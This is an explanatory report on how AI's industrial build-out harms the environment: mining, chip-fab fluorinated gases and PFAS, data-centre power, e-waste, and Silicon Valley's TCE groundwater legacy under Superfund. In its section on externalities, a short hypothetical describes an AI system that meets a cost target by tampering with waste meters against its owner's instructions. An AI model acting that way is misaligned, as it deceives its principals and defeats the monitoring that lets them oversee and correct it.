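# Could AI's industrial growth damage the biosphere without a misaligned AI?

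## What does it mean to damage the biosphere as a side effect?

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs on physical equipment. Companies train and operate AI models, the programs behind chatbots and similar services, on thousands of specialised chips in data centres, which are large buildings full of servers. Making and running those chips takes metals, water, chemicals and a lot of electricity. In the field, "compute" means the chips and data centres together. The current expansion, or build-out, also includes the chip factories, power supply and mines that serve them. Five technology companies put more than $400 billion into capital projects in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. The IEA expected a further rise of 75% in 2026.

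The biosphere is all life on Earth together with the soil, water and air that it lives in. Industries have damaged parts of it for centuries, mostly as an unintended by-product of making something else. AI's supply chain could do the same even if every AI system did exactly what its owners asked. The harm would depend on what each stage of the supply chain releases, how much it produces, how much of the waste is captured, and who pays for the waste that escapes.

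### From mine to scrap

The H100, a graphics card from the American company Nvidia, led AI chip sales in 2023 and 2024. Each card has a processor and several memory chips on a circuit board under a metal heat sink, and a server holds up to eight cards.

Making a server starts with mining. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) lists the materials in a standard server, which weighs about 15.8 kilograms, including about 12 kilograms of iron and its alloys, 1.4 kilograms of aluminium, 1 kilogram of copper, 60 grams of tin and just over a gram of gold. AI servers contain more copper and aluminium, though manufacturers don't publish the exact lists. A metal's weight is a poor guide to the damage done by mining it, since small-scale miners often extract gold with mercury, which ends up in air and rivers.

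Refineries then separate the metal from the ore. Turning bauxite, an aluminium ore, into alumina leaves about 1.35 tonnes of caustic "red mud" for every tonne of alumina, and operators often store it in open ponds. A red mud store at Ajka in Hungary failed in 2010 and caused lasting environmental and health problems.

The processor and memory come from a fab, a factory that makes chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Workers and machines coat, etch and clean each wafer in more than a thousand steps, using around 300 chemicals. Some of these are fluorinated gases that warm the climate far more than the same weight of carbon dioxide (CO2). Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026), in *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, estimate that making one Nvidia H100 graphics card emits the equivalent of 225 kilograms of CO2. Nvidia's own figure is 164 kilograms. The memory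 chips account for most of the gap. The higher estimate is rough because Morand and colleagues replaced missing data with figures from older production lines.

The finished card goes to a data centre, where it draws electricity from a power plant that may be hundreds of kilometres away, and where cooling it may evaporate water. Most of its climate damage happens at this stage. For example, a card that draws 700 watts continuously on a grid that emits 400 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour accounts for about 2.5 tonnes of CO2 a year, roughly ten times the emissions from making it. On a very clean grid, at 20 grams per kilowatt-hour, it accounts for about 120 kilograms a year, and manufacturing becomes a large share of its total emissions.

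Faster AI cards replace older ones after a few years. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes AI's contribution to electronic waste to this quick turnover and to the large number of machines. Proper recycling can recover gold, silver, palladium and copper from old boards, but careless recycling or dumping releases lead, mercury and cadmium. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues, 2025) describes these toxic metals seeping into soil and water near communities that often have no legal recourse against the companies responsible.

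### Costs that the price leaves out

Different companies run most of these stages, often in different countries, and the person who types a question into a chatbot sees none of them. That distance matters because of a basic problem in economics.

Suppose a plant can save 10 by dumping its waste in a ditch instead of treating it, and the dumping costs the neighbours 30 in spoiled wells and medical bills. The owner keeps the saving or passes part of it on to customers, but overall people are 20 worse off. Economists call the neighbours' 30 an externality, meaning a cost that an activity imposes on people or ecosystems not involved in it and that its price leaves out. This can happen without malice or error. A rival that treats its waste has costs 10 higher and may lose business as a result.

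A rule against dumping, a tax of 30, or a court that makes the owner pay the neighbours would each lead the owner to treat the waste for 10, because dumping would no longer be cheaper. These remedies work only if somebody detects the harm, traces it to the plant and has the power to act. If the poison takes twenty years to reach a well, or the well lies across a border, the owner may never have to pay. Ecosystems can't claim compensation, so the 30 covers only harm that someone noticed and put a price on.

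An externality alone does not justify shutting the plant. If treatment cost 50, dumping would be cheaper for society as a whole, though the neighbours would still bear a loss they never agreed to. Much of the argument over AI's environmental footprint likewise concerns real benefits to some people and real harms to others.

AI safety researchers mostly worry about a different source of harm, a misaligned goal, which is an objective that an AI system pursues although its developers or users did not intend it. Suppose the plant's owner has an AI system run it. If the system meets its cost target by tampering with the waste meters against the owner's instructions, the harm comes from a misaligned goal, and better training or closer monitoring might have prevented it. If the owner is content to dump and the system schedules the dumping as instructed, the neighbours lose the same 30, and a more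 obedient AI would only dump more efficiently. The line between the two cases is open to dispute, but the tools for dealing with the obedient system are permits, prices and liability, which governments have also used on factories without AI.

### Local, regional and planetary harm

Local harm affects a site and its neighbours. It becomes serious when it makes people ill, or takes away something they depend on, such as an aquifer that supplies drinking water, for years after the business that caused it has left. Noise and ugly buildings also harm neighbours, but only while the plant operates.

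Regional harm spreads across a river basin or an airshed, the area within which winds carry and mix pollution. It is serious when it changes life for people or species far from any one site, as when a river runs too low in dry months for farms or fish, or dirty air measurably raises the death rate. Schön and colleagues cite studies of Bangka Belitung, an Indonesian province and tin-mining centre, that found poorer water quality, an altered seabed and higher coral mortality.

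Planetary harm affects the whole Earth system, mainly through the atmosphere and oceans. An industry does serious harm at this scale when its added emissions are large enough to change how fast everyone else has to cut theirs. Few industries emit that much, and no single site does.

The usual measure of damage at the planetary scale is the planetary boundaries, nine limits on human pressure that scientists first proposed in 2009. They cover climate change, biosphere integrity (roughly, the survival of species and the working of ecosystems), land-system change, freshwater change, flows of nutrients such as nitrogen and phosphorus, ocean acidification, ozone depletion, fine particles in the air, and "novel entities", which are chiefly synthetic chemicals. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check*, published on 21 September 2026, reports that all but ozone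 depletion and airborne particles have been crossed. We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026) notes that the global figure for particles can hide unsafe air in particular regions. Sangomla's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (2026) places four of the seven crossed boundaries in the high-risk zone: climate change, biosphere integrity, nutrient flows and novel entities.

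Crossing a boundary does not set off a collapse. Thompson (2026), in *9 'boundaries' keep Earth livable. We've breached 7 of them*, quotes the Earth system scientist Katherine Richardson, who compared it to high blood pressure, which raises the risk of a heart attack but does not guarantee one. The AI industry did not cause these crossings. CO2 in the air, for example, passed the limit of 350 parts per million in 1987 and is now at 426. But any new source of emissions adds to a level that is already above the limit.

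The planetary boundaries set no quotas for individual industries, so comparing an industry with them requires a rule for dividing the allowance. Morand and colleagues split allowable emissions equally among the world's people. By that measure, making the AI cards that Nvidia sold in the year to September 2024 used up the climate allowance of roughly 700,000 people, or about 0.01% of the world's population. This figure leaves out the electricity the cards went on to use and all other makers' chips. Morand and colleagues acknowledge that the total is small compared with the rest of the computing industry. They base their case for restraint largely on growth in Nvidia's sales, which rose from about 200,000 cards a quarter in early 2022 to more than a million by the end of 2024.

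### Output, intensity and abatement

One identity covers almost every kind of pollution in the chain:

harm = output × intensity × (1 − share abated)

Output is how much the industry makes or does. Intensity is the pollution or resource use per unit of output, such as grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour. Abatement means capturing or destroying a pollutant before it leaves the plant, so the last term is the fraction of the pollutant that escapes.

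Suppose a chip fab processes 1,000 wafers a month, each wafer leaves 100 grams of waste gas, and a burner destroys 90% of it. The fab releases 10 kilograms a month. If output triples while engineers cut the waste gas per wafer by a fifth and raise the share the burner destroys to 95%, the fab releases 3,000 × 80 grams × 0.05, or 12 kilograms. That is 20% more than before, though with output unchanged the release would have dropped to 4 kilograms.

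The change in harm is the product of the changes in output, intensity and leakage, here 3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.2. Harm grows whenever that product is above one. Good abatement is also fragile. If a burner that destroys 95% of the gas breaks down for one month in twelve, yearly leakage rises from 5% to about 13%.

The power needed to run newly sold AI chips is growing because their total computing power is rising faster than their energy efficiency. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is rising 2.5-fold a year. The hardware's energy efficiency improves by about 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Dividing 2.5 by 1.4 gives about 1.8, so each quarter's new chips need roughly 80% more power than the chips sold a year earlier.

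However, much depends on the unit of output. The IEA found that the energy for a given AI task has dropped at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. More people used AI, and they moved to heavier work, such as video generation and agents that carry out long tasks, which can take hundreds or thousands of times the energy of a short text answer. Energy per query is only one of the three terms, and the terms affect each other, since people request a task more often when it gets cheaper.

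Published research has a similar gap. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 1,291 studies, 523 of them on the environment. Of the environmental studies, 82% reported that AI had a positive effect. Most of those looked at single applications, often tools that engineers had designed to save energy, and even the studies of computing itself tended to stress gains in efficiency, or falling intensity. Energy and CO2 made up 72% of the environmental sample and water less than 5%, so there is little evidence on damage that stays local or regional.

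The identity gives the quantity released or taken, but the harm also depends on the place. Taking a million litres of water matters far more in a desert than beside a large river. The identity also measures a flow, whereas some pollutants accumulate. CO2 stays in the air for centuries and some fluorinated chemicals barely break down at all, so a fab that halves its yearly release of them is still adding to the total in the environment.

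The identity also leaves out benefits. According to the IEA's *Artificial intelligence*, if industry and utilities adopted AI widely to save energy, they could avoid far more emissions than data centres produce, though barriers to adoption and new consumption could reduce the gain. Avoided emissions can fairly be offset against added ones for CO2, which mixes through the whole atmosphere within a year or so, but the same reasoning doesn't work for a solvent in groundwater, because a cleaner power grid in one country does nothing for a well in another.

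### Share, growth and concentration

People who argue about AI's footprint often quote accurate numbers that measure different things. The most common is AI's share of a global total. According to the IEA, data centres, including those that do no AI work, used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025. The IEA expects that share to reach about 3% in 2030. By that measure, AI is a minor burden on the planet, well behind older industries.

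The effects of data centres can also be concentrated in particular places. The same agency expects data centres to account for almost half of the growth in United States electricity demand to 2030, and more than half in Japan. A single large AI data centre can use as much power as 100,000 households, and the largest one under construction could use as much as two million. Data centres can therefore make up a small share of global totals but most of the growth in demand on one regional grid, and a large part of the air pollution or water use around one town. Serious local harm is possible even when the global average is low, though it isn't evidence of harm worldwide.

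The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centres used 17% more electricity that year, while world demand rose by 3%. At those rates, their share of the world's electricity would double in a little over five years, which is close to what the agency projects for 2030, and would exceed a third after twenty-five years. That long extrapolation is not a forecast, because growth at such rates tends to run into shortages of chips, turbines, grid connections or money. The IEA already thinks bottlenecks make the most aggressive scenarios for the next few years less likely, but that growth could be faster after 2030 if investment clears them.

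## What did the first chip boom leave in Silicon Valley's groundwater?

Santa Clara County, at the southern end of San Francisco Bay, was orchard country when electronics firms began to arrive in the 1950s. Its population more than quadrupled by 1980, and the chips made there gave it the nickname Silicon Valley. The chip factories also leaked industrial solvents into the aquifers under the new suburbs. During the 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) identified 29 polluted sites in the county that qualified for Superfund, the federal programme that finds contaminated sites and makes polluters pay to clean them up. *How Silicon Valley industry polluted the sylvan California dream* (Heppler, 2017) attributes 24 of the 29 to high-tech industry. By the end of the 1980s the county had more Superfund sites than any other in the US, and 23 were still being cleaned up in 2017.

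### A clean industry with buried tanks

The chip industry had a reputation for being clean because its plants looked clean. Dust ruins chips, so workers made them in filtered rooms cleaner than a surgical ward. The buildings were low, with lawns and no smokestacks. Cities zoned the plants as light manufacturing, and some let companies build them across the street from houses.

*From Clean Rooms to Dirty Water* (Lécuyer, 2017), a history published in *Information & Culture*, describes chipmaking as first of all a chemical industry. In 1980 the valley's chipmakers used more than half a million gallons of solvents (about 1.9 million litres) and two million gallons of acids. Workers used the solvents to clean wafers between production steps. One of the most common was trichloroethylene (TCE), a degreaser that researchers had linked to cancer in animals by the late 1970s.

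Many solvents burn easily, and under fire rules from 1939 companies stored them in underground tanks. Burial reduced the fire risk but hid leaks. Workers overfilled the tanks, emptied delivery hoses onto the ground and mixed incompatible chemicals in one tank, which caused substantial leaks. Firms also poured acids and solvents into the sewers. A crew that dug up the lines at Intel's first plant found that acid had eaten away the bottoms of the pipes.

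A state survey finished in July 1983 found more than 250 buried solvent tanks, 75% of which had contaminated soil or groundwater around them. Siegel (2017), in *Superfund sites and the vestige of the Silicon Valley manufacturing era*, repeats a count of leaks at 75 of the 96 sites that officials inspected. Heppler cites a study that found the contamination had reached 57 private and 47 public drinking wells by 1992.

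Lécuyer blames a mix of ignorance and negligence. IBM had known since the 1950s that many electronics chemicals were harmful, but it apparently did not tell the chip firms. In the mid-1970s the large firms still handled chemicals much as they had ten years earlier, although they used far more of them. In the identity for harm, output had risen sharply while the share of waste that escaped stayed about the same.

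### Why TCE stays for decades

A leaked solvent drains through the soil to the water table, the level below which water fills every gap between the grains. TCE is almost one and a half times as dense as water, so instead of floating there as petrol does, it keeps sinking through sand and gravel until it meets a layer of clay too fine to enter easily. It pools on the clay and runs down any slope in it, sometimes against the flow of the groundwater. Droplets stay trapped in the pores along the way, so a drilling crew can easily miss most of the solvent.

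Groundwater then dissolves the pools and droplets. A litre of water can hold about a gram of TCE, while the federal limit for drinking water is 5 millionths of a gram per litre, or 5 parts per billion, so water that touches the solvent can reach 200,000 times the limit. One litre of TCE weighs about 1,460 grams, enough to bring some 290 million litres of clean water up to the limit. But even at a gram per litre, groundwater removes the solvent slowly because it often moves less than a metre a day, so a large pool can last for decades.

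Clay makes the problem worse because dissolved TCE diffuses into it while the surrounding water is dirty, then diffuses back out once that water is clean. The time this takes is roughly the square of the distance divided by the diffusion coefficient, which for TCE in clay is around 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ square metres per second. TCE 30 centimetres into the clay takes about ten years to come out, and TCE a metre deep takes about a century.

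People can also breathe in TCE, which evaporates readily from water and rises through the soil above a polluted aquifer. Warm air rising inside a house slightly lowers the pressure at floor level, which draws the vapour in through cracks and gaps around pipes. Groundwater at the drinking limit can produce soil gas with up to about 2,000 micrograms of TCE per cubic metre. The EPA assumes by default that a thousandth of that concentration reaches the rooms above, which gives 2 micrograms per cubic metre, about the level at which the agency's regional office wants quick action in homes.

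Moran, writing for the law firm Stoel Rives, reports that testers have examined about 45 homes in Mountain View since 2015. Some had cracked foundation slabs that let the vapour in. Even short exposure may endanger a pregnancy, particularly in the first three months, so an aquifer can cause harm even if nobody drinks from it.

### Fairchild, AMD and Intel

In the autumn of 1981 Lee Neal, the safety director of the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, led an inspection of its new plant in South San Jose and found a 4,000-gallon tank of waste solvent empty. The solvent had dissolved holes in the tank's fibreglass walls. It had been leaking for at least a year and a half, and more than 55,000 gallons (about 210,000 litres) had gone into the ground. That was roughly a tenth of the solvent that all the valley's chipmakers used in 1980.

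Accounts differ on which solvent reached the drinking water. Heppler reports TCE in nearby wells at almost 20 times the federal limit. Lécuyer identifies the solvent as trichloroethane (TCA), a chemical relative, and is probably right, since of the two, only TCA is on Heppler's own list of wafer-cleaning solvents. The difference matters for health because the federal limit for TCA is 40 times the limit for TCE. The plume spread more than half a mile, under the Los Paseos neighbourhood. The local water company closed the nearest well, then found TCA in a quarter of its others and closed those too.

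Fairchild surrounded the plume with a clay wall 80 to 140 feet (24 to 43 metres) deep, pumped out the water, cleaned it with charcoal filters and returned it to the ground. The work cost $25 million between 1981 and 1986, enough to depress the financial results of a company already in trouble. Fairchild estimated that removing all the contamination might take up to ninety years.

The chipmaker AMD operated on a six-acre site in Sunnyvale from 1969 to 1992 and contaminated it, mainly with the solvent TCE. According to EPA's *Superfund Sites in Reuse in California*, the agency put the site on its Superfund list in 1986, and groundwater treatment was still going on in December 2023, 31 years after production stopped. A self-storage business now occupies the site, and tests inside it found no unacceptable vapour levels. Two neighbouring firms, TRW Microwave and Signetics, also polluted the ground,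 and contamination from the Signetics plant still hinders cleanup of the AMD site. At another former AMD plant in the city, a developer has built townhouses with vapour barriers and air monitoring.

The cleanup of Intel's one-acre Santa Clara III site succeeded. Intel tested chemicals and microprocessors there from 1976 to 2008. The EPA put the site on the Superfund list in 1986 because TCE and other solvents threatened the valley's drinking water. In July 2019, 33 years later, the EPA (2019) proposed removing it because the groundwater met drinking-water standards.

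Most of the clean-ups relied on the method Fairchild used, known as pump-and-treat. It contains a plume well, because the wells draw water inward and filters remove the solvent. It is much worse at restoring an aquifer, because pumping flushes solvent from sand quickly but removes little from clay. The equipment maker Applied Materials pumped its Santa Clara site from 1984 to 2002, and monitoring continues there.

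In Mountain View, after nearly thirty years of treatment, the EPA planned to inject microbes that break down TCE. Moran reports that earlier trials cut TCE from 300 parts per billion to 4, just under the drinking-water limit, and that the EPA's project manager hoped to shorten the clean-up from hundreds of years to decades. The trial results may not hold across a whole aquifer. The microbes strip chlorine atoms from TCE one at a time, and if they stop partway they leave vinyl chloride, a more potent carcinogen.

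### How Superfund assigns the bill

Superfund liability is strict, meaning that a company is liable for the clean-up if its waste escaped, even if it handled the waste as carefully as the standards of the day required. The law also applies to dumping that took place before Congress passed it in 1980. Current owners of the land can be liable as well as the firms that polluted it, though buyers who investigate first have some protection.

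When several firms' waste has mixed, the EPA can usually collect the whole cleanup cost from any one of them. Suppose two companies pollute the same aquifer, cleaning it costs $10 million, and one goes bankrupt. The other pays the full $10 million, or less if it can prove that its part of the damage is separable. If both were solvent, the one that paid could sue the other for a share. This rule suits a place like Sunnyvale, where the EPA wrote one plan in 1991 for AMD, TRW, Signetics and the land outside their properties.

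Companies have long objected that the law punishes conduct that was legal at the time. Silicon Valley is a fair example, since the tanks there were underground because of fire rules. Defenders of the law usually reply that otherwise the neighbours or the taxpayer would have to pay. Neither side disputes that a later bill can't change how a firm handled its waste in 1975. But it can change what firms do now, if they expect the EPA to find the pollution and expect to be solvent when it does.

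### Who forced the clean-up

The pressure on the industry began as a union campaign. In 1977 the lawyer Amanda Hawes, the union activist and former chip-plant solderer Patricia Lamborn, and Robin Baker, who had a background in public health, set up a hotline to recruit women for a study of TCE and breast cancer. Hundreds of workers called. Unions had lost every election in the chip industry since the early 1960s, and the three women concluded that fear of chemicals might persuade workers to unionize when the issue of pay had not. From 1979 they campaigned with a left-wing union, United Electrical Workers, for a ban on TCE. California's workplace regulator cut the permitted exposure to TCE by 75%.

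They also represented three technicians whom Signetics fired after they fell ill and asked for a federal investigation. The case drew in Susan Yoachum, a reporter at the *San Jose Mercury News*, and lawsuits and inspections followed her articles. Firms hired safety engineers to keep the unions out, and according to Lécuyer, those engineers uncovered the leaks by tracking chemicals more closely.

That argument is weakest for the leak that started the scandal. Lécuyer mentions in a note that Fairchild had employed safety engineers since 1960, so the union may have had little to do with the company's inspection. The discovery also drew little attention at first. Fairchild reported the leak in December 1981, and the state water board assigned one person to it.

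Lorraine Ross, who lived across the street from the plant, read a short newspaper item about the leak in January 1982. She had a baby daughter with a heart defect, and her neighbours told her of miscarriages and other birth defects. Ross organised public meetings, Yoachum wrote about them almost daily that spring, and Hawes helped bring lawsuits against Fairchild and the water board. In 1985 the state health department reported that rates of miscarriage and birth defects in Los Paseos were three times the Californian average. Fairchild, IBM and the other defendants settled the following year.

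The settlement did not establish that the water was to blame. Los Paseos was small, so a few cases could change the rate a lot, and people had looked for a cluster there because they already suspected one. State epidemiologists later compared the timing of the heart defects with that of the leak and thought the leak was an unlikely cause.

In 1982 Hawes and Lamborn joined the county's labour council in founding the Silicon Valley Toxics Coalition, led by the lawyer Ted Smith. Smith thought ninety years was far too long for a clean-up, and in 1984 the coalition petitioned the EPA to take over. That autumn the agency proposed its first nineteen sites. The union drive still failed, because residents who wanted clean water had little interest in organising factories. Lécuyer thinks the full extent of the pollution would very likely have stayed hidden without these women, but he concedes that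 Ross's group might have started its own movement.

### New tanks, new solvents and a late ban

Between January 1982 and July 1984 the valley's companies spent an estimated $70 million stopping leaks and starting cleanup. Local fire chiefs, whose own code had put the tanks underground, led the rewrite of the storage rules. City councils from 1983, and the state from 1984, required new tanks to have a second barrier, such as a concrete box, and electronic leak monitoring. The coalition also wanted protection for whistleblowers and a requirement that firms tell cities which chemicals they stored, but industry opposed both and neither passed.

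Changing the solvent helped less than changing the tank. By 1979 a number of firms were replacing TCE with TCA, the chemical that then leaked from Fairchild. The switch reduced a cancer risk but added to the depletion of the ozone layer, and governments agreed to phase out TCA under the Montreal Protocol.

TCE itself stayed legal for decades. Until 2016, the federal law on toxic chemicals required the EPA to choose the least burdensome restriction that would protect people. Congress then removed that condition, and TCE was among the first ten chemicals the agency picked for review. The New York Attorney General's *Brief for States of New York, California* (2026) traces the steps from a toxicological review in 2011 through a risk evaluation in 2020 and a proposed rule in 2023 to the ban on 17 December 2024. The ban came 45 years after activists in Silicon Valley began asking for one.

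Lawsuits challenged the rule at once. Most uses of TCE were illegal by 15 September 2025, according to EPA's *Update on the Status of TSCA Risk Management Rule for TCE* (2025). The rule temporarily allows a few other uses, including making a porous plastic sheet, under workplace safety conditions. After several shorter delays, EPA suspended those conditions until the court case ends, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). Exempt users may therefore keep using TCE without those protections.

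The EPA now intends to reconsider the rule, and eighteen states and the District of Columbia have asked the court to uphold it. Two large unions had sued because they found the ban too weak, but in March 2026 they asked to drop that claim and help defend the rule (Borst, 2026, *Labor unions U-turn on chemical solvent case*). They have reason to worry, because in September 2026 a different appeals court struck down the EPA's rule on another solvent, methylene chloride (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*). That decision does not bind the judges in the TCE case.

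Chipmakers were moving away from TCE well before the ban, so they did not go on using it for the full 45 years. But a country can take that long to outlaw a chemical after its dangers are public.

### How far the comparison with today's fabs holds

A single-walled tank leaking unnoticed for eighteen months is much less likely now. Tank rules, leak sensors and the prospect of a Superfund bill all date from the 1980s or just before, and a company planning a US fab today knows about them. These are the largest change in the record, so the number of new fabs alone is not enough to predict a second Los Paseos.

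But the rules address the kind of failure that people already understand. The 1939 code reduced the danger of fire, but it moved the solvents to a place where nobody was watching for a different danger. Chipmakers still adopt chemicals whose long-term effects are in dispute. *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that two campaign groups sued the EPA in August 2026 for approving two new ones for use in chipmaking. Superfund can cover such chemicals years later, as it now does with two of the persistent fluorinated compounds called PFAS. A federal court upheld their listing as hazardous that same month.

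An AI card may be obsolete within a few years, whereas the solvent from a chip plant that closed in 1992 still needs treatment. Superfund is also an American law, while factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most of the world's advanced chips. A leak there would fall under other rules, and whether anyone discovered it would depend on how freely local residents, reporters and unions could press the company.

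The county's place at the top of the Superfund table should be read with care for the same reason. Lenny Siegel, an environmental campaigner who was then a Mountain View councilman, told the Mountain View Voice that the area is among the worst for solvents in groundwater, but that other parts of the country are far worse for air pollution and petrochemicals. The ranking includes only sites that somebody found and the EPA listed. People in Santa Clara County insisted on drilling, so its list is probably fuller than those of places where nobody looked.

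## Which chemicals do modern chip factories release?

Chipmakers have largely stopped using TCE, the solvent that contaminated much of Silicon Valley's groundwater. Most concern about today's chip factories is over fluorine compounds. Some escape as gases that warm the climate, and others leave in wastewater at concentrations so low that laboratories struggle to measure them.

### What happens to a wafer

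A wafer spends three months or longer in the factory, according to *Chip Production's Ecological Footprint* by Interface, a Berlin technology policy think tank. During that time, machines repeatedly lay down a thin film on the wafer, print a pattern on the film, cut the pattern into it and clean off the debris.

In the step called deposition, gases such as silane react over the hot wafer and leave a solid film on it. They also coat the chamber walls, and flakes from the walls would ruin the next wafer, so the machine regularly cleans itself with nitrogen trifluoride (NF3). A plasma, which is a gas with enough energy to tear molecules apart, splits fluorine atoms off the NF3. The fluorine turns the unwanted deposit into another gas, which pumps remove along with any NF3 that did not split.

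Lithography prints the circuit pattern on the wafer. A nozzle drips photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid, onto the spinning wafer, and most of it flies off the edge and ends up in a waste drum. Some of its solvent evaporates into the exhaust. Light then projects the pattern onto the resist, and a water-based developer dissolves the unwanted parts and carries them to the drain. Anti-reflective coatings often go down the drain too, and *Developmental Toxicity of Photolithography-Relevant Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS)* lists perfluoropentanoic acid as an ingredient in them.

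In etching, a plasma of fluorinated gases such as carbon tetrafluoride (CF4) or sulphur hexafluoride (SF6) removes the film wherever the resist doesn't cover it. Part of the gas passes through unused, and some fragments recombine into other fluorinated gases on the way out.

Fabs clean the wafer between nearly all of these steps, using sulphuric acid, hydrogen peroxide, ammonia and hydrofluoric acid to strip off residue and very pure water to rinse. Most of the waste liquid goes to the fab's own treatment plant, which neutralises it before the water leaves the site. Machines also polish the wafer flat with an abrasive slurry that becomes sludge. *Semiconductor manufacturing wastewater challenges and the potential solutions via printed electronics* reports that the industry's total waste has nearly doubled in eight years.

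Treatment often just moves fluorine from one waste stream to another. A burner on the exhaust breaks a fluorinated gas down into hydrogen fluoride, which a water spray captures and carries into the wastewater. If the plant then adds calcium, the fluoride settles out as a fairly harmless solid that goes to landfill, but most PFAS in the same water stay dissolved.

### Why lithography and etching depend on PFAS

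PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) are synthetic chemicals in which fluorine has replaced some or all of the hydrogen on a chain of carbon atoms. The Semiconductor PFAS Consortium's *Background on Semiconductor Manufacturing and PFAS* (2023) describes the carbon-fluorine bond as the strongest in organic chemistry. Acids, heat, sunlight and bacteria do not easily break it, which makes PFAS useful in chip factories but slow to break down in the environment.

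Lithography needs PFAS mainly because they can form very strong acids. The resist contains a photoacid generator, a molecule that releases acid when light hits it. When the wafer is warm, each acid molecule alters many molecules of resist, so a small dose of light can print the pattern. This works only with a very strong acid. Fluorine strengthens the acid by pulling electrons away from the acid end of the molecule, so it gives up its hydrogen ion far more readily. Fluorinated chains also barely attract other molecules, so a trace of them helps a liquid spread into an even film. Their low refractive index makes them good anti-reflection coatings.

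Etching also depends on fluorine, whose atoms combine with silicon to make a gas that the pumps can remove. Carbon fragments from gases such as octafluorocyclobutane (C4F8) coat the sides of the hole and protect them, so the plasma cuts downwards but not sideways. Modern chips need this because their holes are extremely deep for their width. NF3 and SF6 contain no carbon, so they are not PFAS, but several etching gases are PFAS under the consortium's broad definition.

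The consortium, whose members include Intel, TSMC and their chemical suppliers, has an interest in calling these uses essential, but its account of past substitutions is worth taking seriously because it is unflattering to the industry. Chipmakers agreed in 2006 to phase out PFOS, a toxic PFAS with eight carbon atoms that builds up in the body, and finished in 2011. They replaced it largely with shorter-chain PFAS, which regulators in the US and Europe are now moving against too. Some of the fluorinated fluids that control the machines' temperature are fourth-generation replacements. The industry similarly replaced TCE with a solvent that damaged the ozone layer.

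The January 2026 review *Challenges and Opportunities in PFAS Waste Management for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Gokhale, Cerrón-Calle and colleagues, *Environmental Science & Technology*) concludes that the industry cannot feasibly eliminate PFAS for now, because the manufacturing process is complex and alternatives take time to develop. A new resist has to work with hundreds of other steps, and a fab can't tell whether it does until finished chips come out months later. The move from long-chain to short-chain PFAS took about ten years, even though both are similar fluorinated chemicals.

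The review grew out of a workshop that the US National Science Foundation funded and Intel hosted, and at least one of its authors works for a chipmaker. These ties don't make its judgement wrong. The judgement is about eliminating every use of PFAS at once, so a chipmaker could accept it and still drop PFAS from the easier uses.

### Four grams a day

The best public measurements come from the industry. Seven companies in the consortium volunteered data from 26 fabs in the US, Europe and Asia. According to the industry's statement on the trade site EMSNow, each fab's wastewater contained between 0.002 and 13 grams per day of the PFAS tested for. The average was about 4 grams per day, or about 1.5 kilograms a year.

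Wastewater Digest's *PFAS in semiconductor manufacturing* reports an average PFAS concentration of 840 nanograms per litre in the fabs' wastewater, against about 98 in the treated sewage of 38 American cities and towns. A sewage plant can still release more PFAS in total because it handles far more water. At 98 nanograms per litre, a plant with the group's median capacity, about 114 million litres a day, would release about 11 grams daily, compared with 4 grams from the average fab. The higher concentration in the fab's wastewater is an argument for treating it there, before it mixes with other wastewater.

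Another benchmark is the US drinking-water limit of 4 nanograms per litre for PFOS and its relative PFOA. Diluting 4 grams a day to that level takes a billion litres of water a day, the entire flow of a small river at about 12 cubic metres a second. The comparison is rough, because the limit covers two chemicals that chipmakers have mostly abandoned, and toxicologists know much less about their replacements. But it shows that the same release could be trivial in a large river and a regional problem in a small one that supplies a city.

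### What the standard tests miss

A standard PFAS test compares each substance in the water with a pure reference sample of a known compound. If nobody sells a reference sample, the laboratory can't measure the compound this way. The laboratory also may not know what to look for, because many resist formulas are trade secrets.

Droz, Heron and colleagues (2025) describe gaps in the data on PFAS from chip factories in *Practical Guidance on Selecting Analytical Methods for PFAS in Semiconductor Manufacturing Wastewater*. By their count, 50.9% of the PFAS the industry uses are water-soluble fluoropolymers, long molecules that need different testing methods, and there are hardly any data on how much of them ends up in wastewater. They also know of no published measurements of volatile PFAS in treated chip factory wastewater. The standard tests also tend to miss "ultrashort" PFAS, which have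 three carbon atoms or fewer.

Jacob, Barzen-Hanson and Helbling looked for PFAS beyond the standard list in wastewater from American fabs. Droz and colleagues report that the estimated concentrations of these extra compounds exceeded those of the listed ones. Chen and colleagues did a similar search in Taiwan and found quite different families of PFAS, perhaps because local suppliers sell different chemicals. The 4-gram average is therefore a minimum, and the true figure could easily be more than twice as high.

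It is hard to tell how much higher. At the other extreme, *Sustainable PFAS removal from electronics wastewater through a cost-health trade-off framework* (Wang and You, 2026) projects that electronics and chip manufacturing will discharge 4,400 to 10,900 tonnes of PFAS a year into wastewater by 2035. Releasing even the lower amount would take about three million fabs like those in the survey. Unlike the survey-based estimate, this projection covers the whole electronics industry and assumes no treatment. Figures from Droz and colleagues imply that chipmakers use only about 34 tonnes of PFAS a year in the categories counted, although it is unclear how much of the world's industry that covers. For chip fabs alone, a discharge of between a tonne and a few tens of tonnes a year looks much more plausible than thousands.

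### Filters, membranes and destruction

The established treatments separate PFAS from water without destroying them. Activated carbon works because the molecule's fluorinated tail repels water and clings to the carbon. Shorter tails cling less well, so short-chain PFAS start to pass through the filter early and the plant has to change the carbon more often. Ion-exchange resin also electrically attracts the charged end of the molecule. It catches short chains somewhat better, but other dissolved salts compete for the same sites. Fab wastewater can contain 100 milligrams of fluoride per litre, more than 100,000 times the average PFAS concentration in the industry survey.

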